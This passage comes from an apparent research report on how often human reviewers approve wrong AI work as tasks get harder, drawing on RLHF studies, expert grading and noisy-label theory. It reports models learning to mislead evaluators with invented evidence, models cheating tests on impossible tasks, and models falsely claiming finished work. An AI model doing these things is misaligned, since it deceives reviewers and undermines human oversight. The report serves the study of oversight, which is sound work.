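More capable models may also produce mistakes that are harder to catch. If a judge's FPR rises from 32% to 83%, as in the example from Zhou and colleagues, and its TPR stays the same, the model's odds of being wrong must fall by a factor of 2.6 to keep the share of approved work that is wrong from rising. An improvement from 50% to 72% correct would be just enough.

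People also tend to miss things they rarely encounter. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of AI outputs behaved the same way, they would approve 35 bad outputs from a model that produced 500 per 1,000, and 3 from a model that produced 10 per 1,000. Bad outputs would fall fiftyfold between the two models, but bad outputs that reviewers approved would fall only about twelvefold.

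*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that no target was present, though their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. The shift was larger when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of hard AI work seldom get such feedback, so their shift may be smaller. In some classification experiments without feedback, people shifted the other way and began to see the rare category where it was absent. The pooled studies also showed signs of publication bias, so visual search is weak evidence for how much people's false positive rate will rise when they check programs or research.

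It also becomes harder and costlier to motivate people to check an AI system as it becomes more reliable, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. When the system is reliable, a reviewer who approves everything will usually be right. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that, in a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, those who received better AI recommendations assessed job applications less accurately than those who received worse ones.

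The number of misleading outputs can grow even when their share is small, and the number matters more for preventing accidents. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a study of human supervision in areas where mistakes have severe consequences, gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency grants 50% more harmful approvals.

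### Whether competence or difficulty grows faster

People give more capable models longer and harder tasks, so p can stay level or fall even as models improve.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a way to express this race mathematically. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. A formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) links the horizon h to success at other lengths. Rearranged for a task of length t, it becomes

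(1 − p)/p = (t/h)^β,

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the model's factor from the odds formula. If task length and horizon grow at the same rate, t/h stays constant and so does p.

With β set to 1 for simplicity, tasks in the easy case are one ninth as long as the model's horizon, those in the middle case are as long as the horizon, and those in the hard case are four times as long. For a model with an eight-hour horizon, 32-hour tasks would be the hard case. A successor with a 32-hour horizon would be right half the time on those tasks. If people gave it 128-hour tasks, its success rate would fall back to 20%.

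Even if the model improves fast enough to keep its error rate the same as tasks get longer, the judge may approve a larger share of its wrong work. The person reviewing the 128-hour task has more to check than before and is no more competent.

So far, data on everyday use suggest that models are mostly competent. Anthropic finds that its Claude models succeed at most of the tasks people give them, but less often on tasks that take humans longer. heise online's *AI Use* cites Anthropic figures of 70% success on simple tasks and 66% on complex ones. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to get successful responses. People may have learned to choose work the models can do, which would keep p high without a judge's help.

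These figures cover work that people currently choose to delegate. There is less evidence about work well beyond a model's horizon, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In the extreme case, nobody can do the task, so p is 0 and every approved output is bad, however good the judge is. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. If a model honestly reported failure instead, the judge would have nothing to approve by mistake.

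### Selection for errors that judges miss

The calculations so far treat a model's outputs as fixed. But developers use approvals to train the model, and this affects which mistakes remain. Training discourages errors that the judge catches, because they lower the model's reward, but errors that the judge misses earn the same reward as good outputs.

Suppose a model starts in the middle case, with 50 good and 50 bad outputs in every 100. The judge catches 25 of the bad ones. Training could eliminate those 25 errors by teaching the model either to do the work correctly or to make mistakes the judge doesn't notice. The table assumes the judge's TPR stays at 80%.

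| | Good outputs | Bad outputs | Approval rate | FPR | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 65% | 50% | 38% |
| Caught errors become good outputs | 75 | 25 | 85% | 100% | 29% |
| Caught errors become misleading outputs | 50 | 50 | 90% | 100% | 56% |

Approval rises in both outcomes, but more in the worse one. The FPR reaches 100% in both because the only errors left are those the judge misses, so the FPR can be high after training even when the work has really improved. In this example, the misleading share falls only if training turns more than two thirds of the caught errors into good outputs.

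Which outcome is more likely depends partly on the task. Learning the correct answer may be the simplest way for a model to earn approval if it can find that answer, but otherwise a convincing wrong answer may be the only way. Wen and colleagues observed something close to the worse outcome in their RLHF experiments, where approval rose without a matching rise in correctness.

Filtering produces a milder form of selection, even when the model never changes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses systems that release an answer only after it passes several checks. Suppose half of a model's outputs are good, every good output passes, and a single check approves 20% of the bad ones. If each bad output has an independent 20% chance of passing each check, about 3 in 10,000 approved outputs are bad after five checks. If instead a fifth of the bad outputs always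 pass and the rest never do, one in six approved outputs is bad after the first check, and further checks don't reduce that share.

The two situations would give identical results after one round of checking. Han's example lies between them. A check has an average FPR of 30%, but some errors are more likely to pass than others. After five checks, 4.7% of the approved answers are wrong, whereas a calculation assuming independent errors predicts 0.24%. After ten checks, that calculation is too low by a factor of about 3,000. Each check mainly removes the errors that are easy to catch, so those that remain are increasingly the ones that fool this kind of judge. Han's numbers come from a model and a simulation, and the size of the effect in practice depends on how often judges miss the same errors.

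### Undetected errors in AI research

Bowkis and colleagues apply the selection argument to a case where undetected errors could be especially dangerous. They consider a plan to have AI agents do much of the research needed to make the next generation of agents safe. The research would lead to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Humans would review the work and decide whether to deploy the agent. The argument assumes that the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it.

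Some of this research is what they call crisp, such as a mathematical proof that experts can check. Other parts are fuzzy, meaning they have no clear criteria for success. One hard-to-supervise task of this kind is deciding what experiments imply about a system's safety. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI system the chance to cause serious harm, so they test it in other settings and must judge whether it would behave the same way if it had that chance. Another hard-to-supervise task is combining evidence. Ten papers that each suggest an agent is safe provide much less reassurance if all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how agents behave. The final assessment could then be badly wrong even if no individual paper contained a mistake.

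Human researchers also make errors on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to find, and selection is only one of the reasons. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, which reviewers are not used to looking for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in a test's file name and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some correct solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. Reviewers could not tell these solutions from convincing wrong ones, so J would be near 0. Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to repeat each other's mistakes, and agents may produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

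Together these reasons make a rising FPR plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much it would rise or show that p would be low. Research agents that were right 98% of the time would produce few misleading papers even with poor reviewers. The argument is strongest for tasks where agents learn mainly from human approval, because people would then use the same flawed judgement to train the agents and to check their work.

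Science has always progressed despite undetected errors, an objection that Bowkis and colleagues largely accept. Repeated attempts to build on a wrong idea tend to expose it, especially in fields like physics, where hypotheses are easier to test than in fields like psychology. Physicists abandoned the luminiferous aether, for example, after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. But this process requires that people survive the discovery of a mistake and can act on it. If an overly optimistic safety assessment leads to the deployment of a dangerous system, the first clear evidence of the error may be a catastrophe. People can therefore rely on this process in much of AI research, including safety research whose failures show up in harmless experiments, but not for the final decision to trust a system that could cause great harm.

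One reader of the summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted online objected that people would know some AI research was wrong and trust all of it less, so millions of AI papers might influence them only as much as thousands of human ones. Wasted effort would then be a bigger problem than false confidence. Another reader, who works on verifying physical AI systems, argued that part of the task is easier to check than the paper suggests, because engineers can measure whether tests have covered the relevant situations, but agreed that coverage does not show whether the tests measure the right thing.

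When a large share of approved work is wrong, it is right to trust approval less, provided people know roughly how large that share is. Someone who knew that 77% of approved outputs were bad would give an approved output a 23% chance of being good, but ordinary training on approvals doesn't make this correction.

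## How often are human judges wrong on hard tasks?

Unlike the hypothetical judges in the previous section's three cases, real judges have been studied on several kinds of hard task, with error rates ranging from about 5% of all verdicts to more than half. These figures are not directly comparable because the judges differed in skill and in the time they had, and because some studies measured the overall error rate and others the FPR.

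### Rushed judges

In an early measurement from 2024, Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a language model's answers from before and after RLHF, using 250 questions for each of two tasks. In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on inputs they chose. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had dismissed 10 of the 45 readers and 10 of the 20 programmers they first hired, some for carelessness and some for agreeing blindly with the model, so those who stayed were probably better than typical raters.

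The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on this same task and once with a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing each problem's two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Overall error rate, before and after RLHF | FPR, before and after RLHF | Rise in approval |
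|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves roughly a hundred questions per task, so each rate has a standard error of about five percentage points.

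With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance: they were wrong on more than half of all judgments and approved more than half of the bad outputs. The model chose between two answers and was right about half the time. At that accuracy, the overall error rate is about (1 − J)/2, so J fell from about 0.14 to about −0.17. A negative J here means that most of the approved answers were wrong, so the misleading share was probably above half, though the paper does not report it. Counting undecided evaluators as rejecting an answer does not explain this result, unless they were undecided mainly about correct answers.

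The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They still used the full three minutes on the reading task, and on programs they spent slightly longer (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Arguments for wrong answers, which had often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, became more consistent, and the evidence they invented became more convincing. In one case the model made up quotations containing economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Wrong programs became harder to read and lacked the errors that evaluators looked for first. One passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, and the evaluator was completely confident that it worked.

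When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness instead, the false positive rate rose much less. So even with the same people and questions, how often people are fooled depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

### A dispute about the cause

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had set out to build on these experiments, criticise them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given any of the passage, so they could only favour arguments that sounded right. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly. When the critics reran the training, the model chose the same option, A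 or B, about 98% of the time.

The critics then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only the general reward and did not repeat the human study. The cause of the original result is less clear than they suggest in their summary. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The critics think this may have contributed to the result but does not explain most of it.

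The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. One reader objected that many later papers cite the work as an example of misleading behaviour arising naturally, which this defence does not support.

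The dispute is mainly about whether ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It affects the human error rates less, because people did give those verdicts on those outputs. But in the reading results, people judged arguments from a model that was mostly guessing, which a developer would rarely deploy. Those results show how badly judges can do in unfavourable conditions, and are a poor estimate of how a typical rater does on a typical hard task.

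The result has other limits even if the critics are wrong. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The judges had a time limit, and people without one could have checked the answers. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on these questions, though the previous section described evidence that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch.

### Experts and planted errors

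In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) gave experts more time and a warning. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, coverage of the topic and pacing. Twelve experts, all with a degree and teaching experience, first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that EduPanel could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but did not tell them about the changes.

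The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, meaning they gave the wrong score an agreement rating of 1 or 2. They also rejected 10% of the correct scores. In this report's terms, the FPR was 56% and the TPR 90%, which gives a J of 0.34. The experts caught more of the larger errors: 29% of scores off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A four-point error turns the best possible score into the worst, or the reverse.

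The study measures only how judges treat correct and incorrect outputs. The other two senses of "rare" depend on how often the AI system is right. The table assumes that the experts' TPR and FPR stay the same.

| Correct outputs | Bad outputs approved | Overall error rate | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 15% | 6% |
| 50% | 56% | 33% | 38% |
| 20% | 56% | 47% | 71% |

If EduPanel were right 90% of the time, then of every 100 scores, the experts would approve 81 correct ones and between five and six wrong ones. They would approve most of the errors, but only about 6% of the scores they approved would be wrong.

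The 56% figure may be too high because it counts a neutral rating as a miss, and a reviewer who felt neutral might look again. It may also be too low for realistic errors. Dong and colleagues discarded planted errors that nobody could verify from the video alone or that the experts had not agreed on beforehand, so the rest were unusually easy to check. The estimate is rough because it is based on 26 errors in 12 videos.

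One error that nobody had planted shows that this screening did not ensure that experts who knew how to teach also knew the subject being taught. A video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, wrongly placed the copying of DNA in the stage called prophase I, when it happens before meiosis begins. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one of them remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

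### Does checking get worse as tasks get harder?

The studies discussed so far each cover one level of difficulty or mix several together. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) measured how well people check models' answers across a range of difficulty. The five kinds of task were adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, for example by rearranging a schedule. The researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 according to how often people expected an average person to fail it. Other participants then marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or an evasion, or said they were unsure.

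The researchers looked for a range of difficulty in which people rarely mistook a wrong answer for a right one. They found one only for easy additions and for a fairly wide range of anagrams. On the other tasks, participants accepted wrong answers too often even when the questions were easy. They did not reject more answers as questions got harder and the models made more mistakes. Participants could tell which questions were hard, according to the university's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, but still often accepted wrong answers to them when they could have said they were unsure.

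If people approve about the same share of answers at every level of difficulty while the share of correct answers falls, the misleading share has to rise. When people approve a fraction a of the answers and only a fraction p is correct, then even if they approve every correct answer,

misleading share ≥ 1 − p/a.

Suppose, for illustration, that people approve 60% of answers at every difficulty. When only 20% of answers are correct, at least two thirds of the approved ones must be wrong, regardless of the judges' true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Calculating this bound requires only the approval rate and an estimate of how often the model is right.

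A task can be far beyond a judge's ability to perform but still within their ability to check. Few people can unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", for example, but anyone who sees the answer "acknowledgements" can compare the letters. In contrast, checking a proposed answer to "What is the largest city within 98 km of Altea?" takes almost as much work as answering it from scratch. The assumption that errors are rare may not hold when judges can neither perform a task nor check it.

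Most participants were not experts, and they earned £9 an hour through an online platform. The models dated from 2020 to 2023 and included GPT-4. Specialists judging science questions in their own field would presumably do better, and current models no longer fail at most of these tasks. The finding most likely to last is that people's scepticism did not increase enough as the questions got harder.

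*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Its evaluators tended to skim for keywords, such as the names of countries and institutions, and credit answers that contained the expected names. They filled gaps and smoothed over contradictions in fluent answers, and their scores stayed mostly positive even when the content was biased, contradictory or out of date. Such skimming takes about as much effort on a hard question as on an easy one and gives about the same verdict. The study did not measure an error rate, so it supports this explanation but does not confirm it.

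*The Shared Word* (2026) compared people and models on Dutch word puzzles. Most models did worse on the puzzles that people found hard. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 47% of the puzzles that all three human judgments got right and 18% of those that all three got wrong. For such a model, p is lower on the same questions where human judgment fails, the combination that made the previous section's hard case so bad. The strongest model in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, was an exception, solving 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. On such puzzles, someone who trusted the human answers would mark most of the model's correct solutions as wrong. When a capable model works beyond its judges' competence, wrong rejections can be more common than wrong approvals.

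### Experts grading proofs

Mathematical proofs are hard for most people, but specialists can check them line by line. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to qualifying. In four weeks, the judges graded 5,062 AI-written proofs for 1,010 problems, mostly at the level of difficult high-school competitions. They marked 43% of the proofs correct. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who graded them independently and agreed 90.4% of the time.

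If each judge errs with probability e, independently of the other, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − e)² + e²,

which gives an e of about 5%. This is an overall error rate, and by that measure errors were rare. The misleading share is probably higher. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Suppose, for simplicity, that all of them did. Judges would then never reject a good proof, and all their mistakes would be misleading outputs. To match both the 90.4% agreement and the 43% approval, about 62% of the proofs would have to be bad, and each judge would approve about 8% of those. Around 12% of the proofs marked correct would then contain an error that the judge had missed. (This calculation is the author's own and treats the judges' misses as independent.)

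The formula also counts two judges as right when they overlook the same flaw, because they agree. If another 5% of all the proofs contained a flaw subtle enough to fool every judge, the real error rate would be twice as high, but the rate of agreement would hardly change. Subtle flaws are the most likely to fool everyone, so figures based on agreement are probably least reliable for the errors that matter most here.

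The judges also had advantages that raters seldom have at work. They saw an official solution whenever one existed. They could decline to grade proofs they found too complex or outside their expertise, which removed some of the hardest cases from the data. After the first few hundred proofs, they also saw an AI-written summary of possible problems, which they said helped them find errors. The 5% error rate therefore applies to experts who had this help and were grading proofs they felt able to judge.

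Other studies of proof grading found similar results. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed 87% of the time on the quality of students' solutions, and disagreements often arose because one had missed an error. Agreement was lower in *GTBench* (2026), which used proofs in graduate-level graph theory, the mathematics of networks. One pair of experts had agreement scores of 0.57 and 0.52, which the study classes as moderate. Harder material may explain the difference, but the studies used different grading schemes and measures of agreement, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

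Experts still catch errors that AI judges let pass. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a university-level proof that holds only for connected graphs, meaning networks in one piece, but never states that assumption. The human expert gave it half marks, while the AI judges did not penalise the omission properly. In other cases an AI judge noticed a fatal error and still gave generous credit. But *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which compared an automatic grader with experts on 840 solutions by AI models, found that the grader might pick up points that human graders overlook, though it sometimes missed high-level logical errors. Neither experts nor AI judges are therefore a safe standard for measuring the other.

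### Fifteen thousand pages of group theory

The strongest evidence that people can keep serious errors rare in very hard work comes from pure mathematics. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and mathematicians spent much of the twentieth century proving that their list of these groups was complete. Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* puts the proof at 15,000 pages. More than 100 people wrote the first version in about 500 journal articles. According to Plus Magazine, only a few people in the world understand proofs this long and complex.

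In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of this result, the classification of finite simple groups, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. A computer-checked (or formalised) proof spells out every step in a language that a program can verify, so checking it does not depend on a reader's patience or attention. Axiom Math reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, completed the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The theorem is true, so the specialists reached the right conclusion after decades of work at the edge of human competence, with no known answer to check against.

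Mathematicians approved the proof of the classification of finite simple groups too early. They announced it as complete in 1983, but it had a serious problem that, according to Plus Magazine, took nine years and another paper of more than 1,000 pages to repair. They were right in 1983 that their list of groups was complete, but it was misleading to say they had proved it. Specialists found the problem themselves, long before any computer could check the work. They have also been rewriting the proof in a more orderly form. *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, by Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, is a running list of corrections to the new version and credits more than a dozen people by name with finding errors.

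Whether errors were rare therefore depends on what one counts. Few of the 15,000 pages can contain a serious error, since the argument as a whole survived, but a larger share of the 500 articles may contain a small one. The most important verdict, that the proof was finished, was wrong for years.

Formal checking has found gaps in other accepted proofs. *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof*, a New Scientist report shared by Wheeler (2024), describes an error that Antoine Chambert-Loir found while translating the proof for a computer. Mathematicians quickly repaired it. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a Fortune report carried by QOSHE, describes a gap that Axiom Math's software found in a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976. Aumann had stated an assumption without proving it. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens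 of times at Harvard, asked colleagues about the gap, and they told him that Aumann surely knew the assumption held. If each reader trusts the author in this way, a proof gets far fewer independent checks than it has readers.

These cases are not a random sample, because people choose to formalise famous results that they expect to be true, and news reports favour surprising errors. Still, they suggest that mathematicians miss gaps in proofs more often than they believe false theorems. A mathematician who accepts a result has usually tried examples, seen related results and used it in other work, so the conclusion can be well supported even when the written proof is not. An AI system's report may be the only support for its conclusion.

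### What time, expertise and later checking contribute

The classification and the reading task differ in almost everything that could affect a judge.

| Judges | Time for each verdict | Help available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced readers | 3 minutes | The passage | 41% to 59% of all verdicts wrong |
| Programming students | 10 minutes | Their own tests | 31% to 46% of all verdicts wrong |
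| Olympiad-level judges of proofs | Far less than hours | Official solutions, AI summaries, the option to abstain | About 5% of all verdicts wrong, if misses are independent |
| Specialists in group theory | Decades | Each other's work, repeated rewriting | Mostly minor errors in a true theorem |

Time matters on the reading task, since untimed readers set its answer key, but the programming results show that slightly more time may not help. After RLHF, the students worked slightly longer and ran slightly more tests, yet judged the programs much less accurately because the extra tests were of a kind the programs already passed. More time helps when judges use it for different checks, such as working through the program's logic or trying very large inputs.

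To catch an error, judges need the relevant expertise. The teachers in the EduPanel study were well qualified to judge pacing but missed a mistake in biology. The relevant expertise exists for most of the questions in the study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, but the participants did not have it. A developer can often correct this kind of failure by hiring different judges, but not when a task exceeds the competence of the best available specialist.

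Later checking may reduce errors the most, at least in mathematics. In the simplified calculation for Dekoninck and colleagues, 12% of the proofs that one judge approves are wrong. If a second judge also had to approve each proof, and missed errors independently of the first, the share would fall to about 1%. Real judges miss some of the same errors, so the true gain would be smaller. But when mathematicians build on a result for decades, they can expose some of the errors that all its readers missed.

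Most judgments used in training AI don't get this scrutiny. A rater spends minutes on an output, the developer uses the verdict within weeks, and no one spends years building on it. The classification is a better guide to what a scientific community can eventually establish than to how often a rater is wrong today. It also took place in a field where people can check whether each step follows from earlier ones. They have fewer such checks when deciding what an experiment implies or whether a plan is wise, however long they work at it.

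### Tasks that nobody can check

No study has directly measured how often people are wrong on tasks that no human can check. To count errors, researchers need to know the right answers, and in every study described here they got them in a way that works only when somebody can do or check the task. Wen and colleagues used questions that people could answer but gave the judges too little time. Dong and colleagues inserted the errors themselves, so they could recognise them. The studies of proofs compared one expert with another, and the studies of puzzles relied on solutions the setters already knew.

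These methods bias the results in different directions. A time limit can make judges look worse than they would be on a harder task with ample time. Studies that rely on known errors may make judges look better than they would be beyond human competence, because an error that a researcher can recognise is probably easier to spot than one that no researcher can. Studies of agreement miss errors that all the judges share, and those probably become more common as judges approach the limits of what anyone knows. Nobody knows how large these biases are, so an error rate extrapolated from the existing results would mean little.

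Formal proof checkers have begun to loosen this restriction. A program can now check an argument on the scale of the classification, which no single person could do with confidence. Researchers could ask mathematicians to referee written proofs that are too long or too intricate for them, and score their verdicts against the checker's. That would measure how often people err on tasks beyond their own competence, and perhaps eventually beyond any human's. It would work only for claims that someone can state precisely enough for a computer, and a person would still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the written one.

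## Can a model recover the truth when most of its labels are wrong?

In the worst of the studies just described, people got 58.5% of their verdicts wrong. A model can sometimes learn the truth even from labels that bad, depending mainly on whether the errors are random or recur on the same kinds of input. Random errors can outnumber correct labels and still leave a usable signal. For recurring errors, a leading theory of weak-to-strong training gives guarantees only if the judge is right more than half the time on good outputs and more than half the time on bad ones.

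### Random errors at fixed rates

Suppose a judge rejects good outputs with one fixed probability and approves bad outputs with another, regardless of what the outputs contain. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) proved that a learner with enough data can approach the accuracy of the best possible classifier if the two probabilities add up to less than 1. Angluin and Laird (1988) had studied a simpler case, in which both classes have the same error probability and it is below one half.

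The probability of rejecting a good output is 1 − TPR, and the probability of approving a bad one is the FPR. The condition is therefore

(1 − TPR) + FPR < 1,

which is the same as J > 0. The judge only has to approve good outputs more often than bad ones.

The hard case from earlier meets this condition. The judge rejects 30% of good outputs and approves 60% of bad ones. The two rates add up to 0.9, so the verdicts still contain a usable signal, even though 54% of them are wrong.

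Ordinary training would miss this signal. If an output has probability η of being good, given everything the model can see, the judge approves it with probability

FPR + J × η.

In the hard case, the probability that the judge approves an output is 0.6 + 0.1η, which ranges from 60% for an output that is certainly bad to 70% for one that is certainly good. Approval is always more likely than rejection, so a model that predicts the more likely verdict will approve everything. Natarajan and colleagues show that the right cut-off is halfway between the FPR and the TPR, which is 65% here. The model should therefore treat an output as good only if its predicted probability of approval is above 65%.

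Their other method changes the loss, the penalty that training minimises. In the hard case, it counts each approval as four approvals minus three rejections, and each rejection as seven rejections minus six approvals. On average, a good output then contributes 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 approval and no net rejections, while a bad output contributes one rejection and no net approvals. The correction is exact on average, but it magnifies chance fluctuations because a single verdict can count up to seven times.

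Because of these fluctuations, a model needs many more verdicts when J is small. Suppose it can recognise a group of outputs that are either all good or all bad, and has to decide which. By the author's own calculation, to be about 98% sure it needs roughly five verdicts in the easy case, where J is 0.7, and roughly 400 in the hard case, where J is 0.1. Accuracy also fell in experiments, though by varying amounts. Natarajan and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in both classes, which gives a J of 0.2. On an artificial dataset with two features, accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 88.5%. On a set of 270 heart records, one of their methods scored 83% when they flipped 20% of the labels and 57% when they flipped 40%.

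Both methods also need the judge's error rates. Natarajan and colleagues usually chose them by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one whose predictions best matched held-out labels, which were just as noisy. This would probably fail in the hard case, where a rule that approves everything matches 62% of the judge's verdicts and a perfectly accurate rule matches only 46%. A developer who tuned for agreement would therefore choose the rule that approves everything. Moderate mistakes in the assumed rates did little harm in the experiments, but the hard case leaves little room for them, because any cut-off below 60% approves everything and any cut-off above 70% rejects everything.

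If J is negative, as it seems to have been in Wen and colleagues' reading task, the labels still contain information, but bad outputs are more likely to be approved than good ones. A developer who knew this could reverse every label. The verdicts alone would not reveal that J is negative, because a judge with a J of −0.2 produces the same pattern of verdicts as a judge with a J of 0.2 would if the good and bad outputs were swapped.

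### More than two possible labels

A verdict of "approve" or "reject" can be wrong in only one way. With more possible labels, errors can be spread across many wrong answers, so the correct label can be the most common one even if only a small share of the labels are correct. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how small that share can be while networks still learn the right answers. Their networks are old, but people still cite the results in arguments about human error.

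In one experiment, researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added 100 randomly chosen labels for every correct one. About ten of those 100 matched the correct digit by chance, so about 11 of every 101 labels were right, while each of the nine wrong digits appeared about 10 times. The best network still classified 91% of new digits correctly, although 89% of its training labels were wrong. On a dataset of small photographs with ten classes, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

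A network can learn from mostly random labels because each training step averages over a batch of examples. Random wrong labels push the network in many directions and roughly cancel out, while correct labels all push it the same way. This cancellation requires a lot of data. With ten random labels for each correct one, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels, or 22,000 in all, to reach 90% accuracy on the digits. With fifty random labels for each correct one, it needed about 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 in all.

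Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of correct labels fixed while adding wrong ones. When tasks get harder for human judges, the number of correct labels also falls, unless the developer pays for more judgments. Rolnick and colleagues point out that losing correct labels does more damage than adding wrong ones.

They also tested biased errors. With twenty added labels for each correct one, they gradually concentrated the errors on particular wrong digits, so that many sevens, for example, might be labelled "one". Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one, then dropped sharply, to roughly 50% when the two were equally frequent. The results were similar whether or not the most common wrong digit was one that networks easily confuse with the correct one.

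The same condition is much stricter for a judge who can only approve or reject. The correct label is the most common one only if the judge is right more than half the time on good outputs and more than half the time on bad ones. In the hard case, the judge approves 60% of bad outputs, so the most common label for a bad output is "approved". Ordinary training would fail in this case, and only a correction such as the 65% cut-off could recover the truth.

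### What the digits say about human error

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue on the forum LessWrong, an optimist and a pessimist argue about AI safety. The optimist brings up the digits and asks why biased human ratings would do more than make a model perform slightly worse. The dialogue ends before the pessimist answers fully. In the comments, the user johnswentworth continues the pessimist's side, which rests on Yudkowsky's argument that raters' errors are regular and predictable.

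One of the examples there is a falsehood that most people believe. A model may have been trained on papers by experts who know the truth, but the raters and developers don't know it, so they approve when the model repeats the falsehood. The most common label for that question is therefore wrong. Rolnick and colleagues didn't test this case, since the correct label in their experiments was always at least as common as any other.

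Accuracy counts only a network's top answer, so a network can score well even if it has learned the errors in its labels as well as the truth. For example, labelling many sevens as ones is a regular error that is easy to describe. A network that had learned exactly how often this error occurs would still score perfectly as long as "seven" remained the more likely label. The networks' success at giving the right digit therefore doesn't show that they didn't learn such errors.

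The experiment supports the claim, which both sides could accept, that regular errors do little harm to a model's top answer as long as correct labels outnumber them on each kind of input. It doesn't show how often human errors meet that condition. Rolnick and colleagues also let the errors depend only on the digit, not on the particular image. A human judge's mistakes usually depend on what is in the output, so they may be common for some outputs and absent for others.

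### Errors fixed by the input

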